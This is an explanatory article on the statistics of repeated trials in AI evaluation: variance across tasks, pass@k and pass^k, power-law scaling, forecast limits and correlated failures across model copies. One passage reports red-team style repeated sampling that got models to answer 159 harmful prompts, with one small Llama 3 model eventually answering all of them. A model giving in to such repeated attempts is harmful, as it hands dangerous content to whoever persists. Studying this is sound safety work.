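People use repeated trials to support claims about a single prompt, a fixed benchmark, new tasks of the same kind, and many copies of a model in the same situation. The same data can be enough to decide one of these claims but not another. For example, a million correct moves in the Towers of Hanoi are strong evidence about one puzzle, one model and one prompt, but weak evidence about anything else.

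### Four claims and the variance behind them

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, divide a test of an agent into levels. A scenario is a setting such as banking support, with its own tools and starting data. Each scenario contains many tasks, and the agent attempts each task several times. Suppose a tester draws M tasks independently from a larger population and runs each one N times. If runs are independent once the task is fixed, the average failure rate in the test has variance

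Var(θ)/M + E[θ(1 − θ)]/(MN)

The formula divides the input-driven variance by the number of tasks, and the sampling variance by the total number of runs. Running each task more times therefore reduces only the sampling part, while adding tasks reduces both.

| Claim | Variance that matters | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent handles this refund request 95% of the time | Sampling variance on that request | More runs of it |
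| The model solves 60% of this benchmark | Sampling variance on the benchmark's tasks | More runs of each task |
| The model would solve 60% of similar tasks | Input-driven and sampling variance | More tasks |
| If 1,000 copies meet the same situation, at most 150 will fail | Almost entirely input-driven variance | Many tasks, each with several runs |

The input-driven variance adds no uncertainty to the benchmark claim because the tester has run every task the claim covers. In the claim about 1,000 copies, this variance describes how much outcomes will vary rather than how much the tester knows, so more testing can measure it but can't reduce it.

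Milletarì and Kundu illustrate the difference with a simulation of 20 tasks, whose success probabilities they drew evenly between 0 and 1. With 20 runs per task, the average success rate was 48.3%. Its standard error was 2.0 percentage points as an estimate for those 20 tasks, but 7.3 points as an estimate for the population of tasks they came from. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gives 2.5 points, which is too large for the first purpose and too small for the second. Zhou and colleagues found both errors in their LeetCode data.

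With such tasks, the best way to spend 400 runs depends on the claim. The formula gives these standard errors for the success rate on new tasks:

| Tasks | Runs per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 6.8 points |
| 40 | 10 | 5.0 points |
| 200 | 2 | 2.9 points |
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 points |

Even unlimited runs of 20 tasks would leave an error of 6.5 points. Running 400 tasks once each gives the best estimate of the average, but it can't show whether copies fail together, because measuring that requires at least two runs of the same task. Running 200 tasks twice each is only slightly less precise and also lets the tester estimate ρ.

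In its guidance *New Report* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). Miller (2024) had already proposed treating benchmark questions as a sample from an unseen population. NIST tested 22 models and found that two models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

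NIST also compares two sets of questions with the same average score but different amounts of correlation. Models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. Their results on any one question were more consistent for the table problems, but varied more from one table problem to another. Copies given the same table problem would therefore be more likely to fail together than copies given the same logic question.

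All of these calculations assume that the tasks are independent draws from the population of interest. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more runs can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. More tasks from the same few settings can't correct it either. A test with 500 tasks from five kinds of business has a sample of only five kinds of business, so it is weak evidence about a sixth.

### pass@k and pass^k in practice

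Many tests of agents report both pass@k (at least one of k runs succeeds) and pass^k (all k succeed). A recent example is *T1-Bench* (2026), which covers agents that use software tools in conversation. Testers usually make more than k runs of each task and calculate both figures from the counts. If a task succeeds in c of n runs, the standard estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k)/C(n, k)

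Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The formulas give the fraction of possible groups of k recorded runs that contain at least one success (pass@k) or only successes (pass^k). The tester then averages each fraction over tasks. If an agent succeeds in 7 of 10 runs on a task, there are 120 groups of three, of which 35 contain only successes and 1 contains only failures. The estimates are 35/120, or 29%, for pass^3 and 119/120, or 99%, for pass@3.

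Raising each task's observed success rate to the power k, such as 0.7³ = 34% for pass^3, gives an estimate that is too high on average because it effectively counts some runs more than once. The bias can be large when there are few runs. For a task that succeeds half the time, the true pass^4 is 6.25%, but this method gives 16.6% on average with four runs.

A worse mistake is to raise the average success rate of the whole benchmark to the power k. Data from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced pass^k, show how large the error can be. *τ-bench* tested customer-service agents on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, with another language model playing the customer. A run succeeded only if the agent left the company's database in the one correct final state and gave the customer all the required information.

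GPT-4o, the best agent at the time, succeeded in 61.2% of retail runs. If all the tasks had been equally hard, eight runs of one task would all have succeeded with probability 0.612⁸, or 2%. The measured rate of eight successes in eight runs, called pass^8, was just under 25%, about twelve times as high. This figure is evidence of inconsistency, as Yao and colleagues say, because an agent that always repeated its result on each task would have scored 61.2%. It is also evidence that successes cluster on the easier tasks. The agent ran at temperature 0 and the simulated customer at temperature 1, which means that much of the variation between runs came from the customer's words.

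*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts these tests to Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing pass^3 by the average success rate. This ratio is the probability that two more runs succeed once one has succeeded. It is useful to a customer, but it depends on both the agent's ability and the correlation between its runs. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has an ICC of 0 and a ratio of 0.81. An agent that succeeds half the time overall has a ratio of 0.63 if its ICC is 0.5 and task difficulty follows a beta distribution.

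A change to a model can also affect its average success rate, pass@k and pass^k differently. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on about 500 business tasks in five scenarios. In banking support, the average success rate rose from 47.9% to 62.4%, with gains on 69 tasks and losses on 28. Over all five scenarios, however, the difference in pass@5 was no longer statistically significant, and pass@20 was almost the same for both versions. Estimated pass^k was higher after training. Similarly, in the earlier comparison of Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B-Preview, reinforcement learning helped most when each problem got only one attempt.

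### How a few tasks govern large numbers of attempts

For one task, each extra attempt multiplies the probability that every attempt fails by the same factor, θ. For a whole benchmark, the share of unsolved tasks often falls much more slowly. Brown and colleagues found that a power law described many of their curves fairly well. Under that law, once most tasks are solved, making ten times as many attempts divides the unsolved share by a roughly constant factor.

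*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how both patterns can hold at once. Suppose a model solves 90% of tasks on half of its attempts, 9% on one attempt in 100, and the last 1% on one attempt in 10,000.

| Attempts per task | Tasks still unsolved | Share of these from the hardest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.9% | 2% |
| 10 | 9.2% | 11% |
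| 100 | 4.3% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.9% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 100% |

The hardest tasks barely affect the average score, but after 1,000 attempts they account for nearly all the remaining failures. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the probability of k attempts all failing follows a power law k⁻ᵇ when the success probability p = 1 − θ has a density roughly proportional to pᵇ⁻¹ near zero, and that the converse holds under mild conditions. The beta distribution has such a density. In the earlier example with μ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.75, b is 0.3, so using ten times as many copies only halves the probability that all of them fail, from 4.6% for ten copies to 2.3% for a hundred and 1.1% for a thousand.

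Tests of the explanation used mathematics problems and repeated attempts to make models answer 159 harmful prompts. In both, the results for individual items followed the exponential pattern, while the averages usually followed a power law. The exception was a small Llama 3 model that eventually answered every harmful prompt. Because no prompt was nearly impossible to get answered, the share it had not yet answered fell faster than a power law predicts.

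Scoring errors also matter when a result depends heavily on a few tasks. Brown and colleagues report that Llama 3 70B could not reach 100% on GSM8K, even with 10,000 attempts per problem, because one answer in the key was wrong. Yao and colleagues looked for such errors before publishing their benchmark by running each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checking every task with few or no successes.

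### Forecasting beyond the runs at hand

The standard formula for pass@k works only if each task has at least k runs. Because running every task 1,000 times takes a lot of compute, researchers often fit a curve to the results of fewer runs and extend it to larger k. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) presents one such method for when compute is too limited to measure pass@k directly.

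*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) shows that forecasts for more copies than were run on each task depend on assumptions that the data generally can't test. If θ is the chance that a run fails on a given task, the probability that k copies all fail is the average of θᵏ across tasks. With n runs per task, even an unlimited number of tasks reveals only the averages of θ, θ², and so on up to θⁿ. When k is greater than n, the data therefore usually leave a range of possible values for that probability.

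For example, the three models compared earlier, all with μ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.75, have the same averages of θ and θ², so a tester who ran every task twice could never tell them apart, however much they differ over ten copies.

To see how wide the range is for real models, Singh and Singh used the 10,000 runs per problem that Brown and colleagues published. They calculated which failure rates after 1,000 attempts would be compatible with the results of only 16 or 64 runs per problem, assuming the tester had an unlimited number of similar problems.

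| Model and test | Unsolved after 1,000 attempts | Range from 16 runs | Range from 64 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, MATH | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| Llama 3 70B, GSM8K | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| Llama 3 70B, CodeContests | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

The ranges from 64 runs are narrow, but they leave out the uncertainty from having only 127 to 140 problems. No simple rule gives the number of runs needed. In an artificial example, Singh and Singh changed only the easy tasks, and the relative width of the range at 16 runs varied by a factor of 28.

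Fitting a curve hides this uncertainty because it gives a single value, which may even fall outside the range. On GSM8K, a beta-binomial model fitted to 64 runs per problem predicted that 0.001% of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, which was about 200 times too low. Nearly all the remaining failures came from a single problem, which the language model solved in 13 of 10,000 runs. It solved every other problem more than 20% of the time, and a smooth beta curve can't represent one isolated hard problem. On the other three sets, the same method predicted somewhat too many failures. Singh and Singh want testers to label such forecasts as dependent on a statistical model and to check them against runs that were not used in the fit.

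### When a test finds no failures

Suppose a tester runs 100 prompts ten times each and sees no failures. If the 1,000 runs were independent trials with the same failure rate μ, the probability of this result would be (1 − μ)¹⁰⁰⁰. That probability falls below 5% when μ is above about 0.3%, so the tester could claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.3%.

For new prompts, this claim is too strong. The formula for the effective number of votes extends to runs spread over several prompts:

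effective number of runs = MN / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.75, the 1,000 runs carry about as much information as 129 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 2.3%. This figure is approximate because the formula matches the variance of the average rather than the probability of seeing no failures. If difficulty follows a beta distribution, the exact bound for this ρ is about 1.65%. If all the failures come from a few prompts that each fail about three quarters of the time, it is about 2.2%.

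The tester also can't learn ρ from these data, because when every run succeeds there is no variance to divide between prompts and sampling. Any value of ρ has to come from other tests, and an ICC from one mix of tasks may not apply to another. A Bayesian analysis, such as the hierarchical models that *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes for AI test results, would still produce an estimate, but without any failures it would depend mainly on the analyst's starting assumptions.

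The safe choice is to count only prompts. The first runs of the 100 prompts are 100 independent trials, whatever ρ is, and they give a bound of about 3%. The same 1,000 successes thus support very different limits, depending on the claim:

| Claim | 95% upper limit | How to lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of one particular prompt | 26% | Run that prompt more often |
| Average failure rate on these 100 prompts | 0.3% | Run the prompts more often |
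| Average failure rate on new prompts | 3% | Test more prompts |
| Share of new prompts on which every copy fails | 3% | Test more prompts |

The 0.3% limit is valid for the fixed set of 100 prompts even if some are much harder than others, because uneven difficulty makes a test with no failures less likely at a given average failure rate. To claim 0.3% for new prompts without assuming anything about ρ, the tester would need about 1,000 different prompts. Running the original 100 prompts a hundred times each would leave the limit for new prompts at 3%.

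This method is impractical for much rarer failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studies events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which can become almost certain to occur when a model is used widely enough. To set an upper limit of one in a billion on the failure rate, a tester would need to run about three billion different prompts without a failure.

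Parulekar and Liu instead broke a rare event into a series of more common steps. A one-in-a-million event could consist of six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance of happening once the previous step has happened. They applied this method to the internal calculations of very small models to estimate how often a random input would make a given token the model's top choice. Decoding was deterministic, so repeating an input would have added no information. Their estimates also rely on an approximate description of the model's typical internal states, and errors in that description can bias the results.

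### A thousand copies in one situation

The claim about many copies needs a separate calculation, because even a correct average failure rate doesn't show how many copies can fail at once. Suppose 1,000 copies with an average failure rate of 10% all receive the same randomly chosen input. On average, 100 of them fail. By the variance formula used for voting, the standard deviation is about 9.5 copies if they fail independently and 260 if ρ is 0.75. With independent failures, the number that fail would nearly always be between 70 and 130. If ρ is 0.75 and difficulty follows a beta distribution, then on 85% of inputs fewer than about 100 copies fail, and on 5% of inputs more than 900 do.

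A company with enough staff to correct 130 failures at once would almost never run short if copies failed independently, but it would run short on about one input in seven if their failures were correlated. As with votes, adding copies whose failures are correlated barely makes the share that fails more predictable.

Spreading the copies over different inputs does help. If the inputs are independent, the standard deviation of the number of failures depends on how many copies share each one:

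| How 1,000 copies are spread | Standard deviation of the number that fail |
|---|---|
| All on one input | 260 |
| Ten on each of 100 inputs | 26 |
| One on each of 1,000 inputs | 9.5 |

A company can therefore have a predictable number of failures on an ordinary day and a very different number on a day when many customers ask about the same event, and it could not foresee this from its average failure rate.

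### What a report of repeated trials should state

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) is the most recent international guidance, written for ten members including the United States, Japan and the European Union. It advises testers to run several trials per item, report uncertainty, and record both the sampling settings and the method for combining trials, since pass@k, a majority vote and an average measure different things. It does not cover how to interpret results or the special problems of testing agents. The guidance builds on a draft that NIST opened for comment in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026).

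A report should first state its claim and the population of tasks the claim covers. It should give the number of tasks and the number of runs per task separately, since 1,000 runs could mean 1,000 tasks run once each or one task run 1,000 times. To show what differed between runs, it should also state the model version, the temperature, whether the runs had different seeds, whether the software reused stored answers, and whether the tester reset the environment each time. If every run used the same wording, pass^k may overstate reliability for customers who each phrase the request differently.

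Most importantly, the report should include the number of tasks at each count of successes. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks five times each:

| Successes out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 12 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 70 |

From these six numbers, a reader can calculate that the agent succeeds in 81.2% of runs and that pass@5 is 88%. Pass^5 is 70%, compared with 35% if runs were independent. Two runs of the same task both fail 14.7% of the time, compared with 3.5% under independence, and the ICC is about 0.73. The 95% margin of error on the average success rate is about 1.8 percentage points for these 100 tasks and 6.8 points for new tasks. A reader can't calculate pass^10 from the table, so a report that gives a figure for it should state which forecasting model was used and how well that model predicted held-out results.
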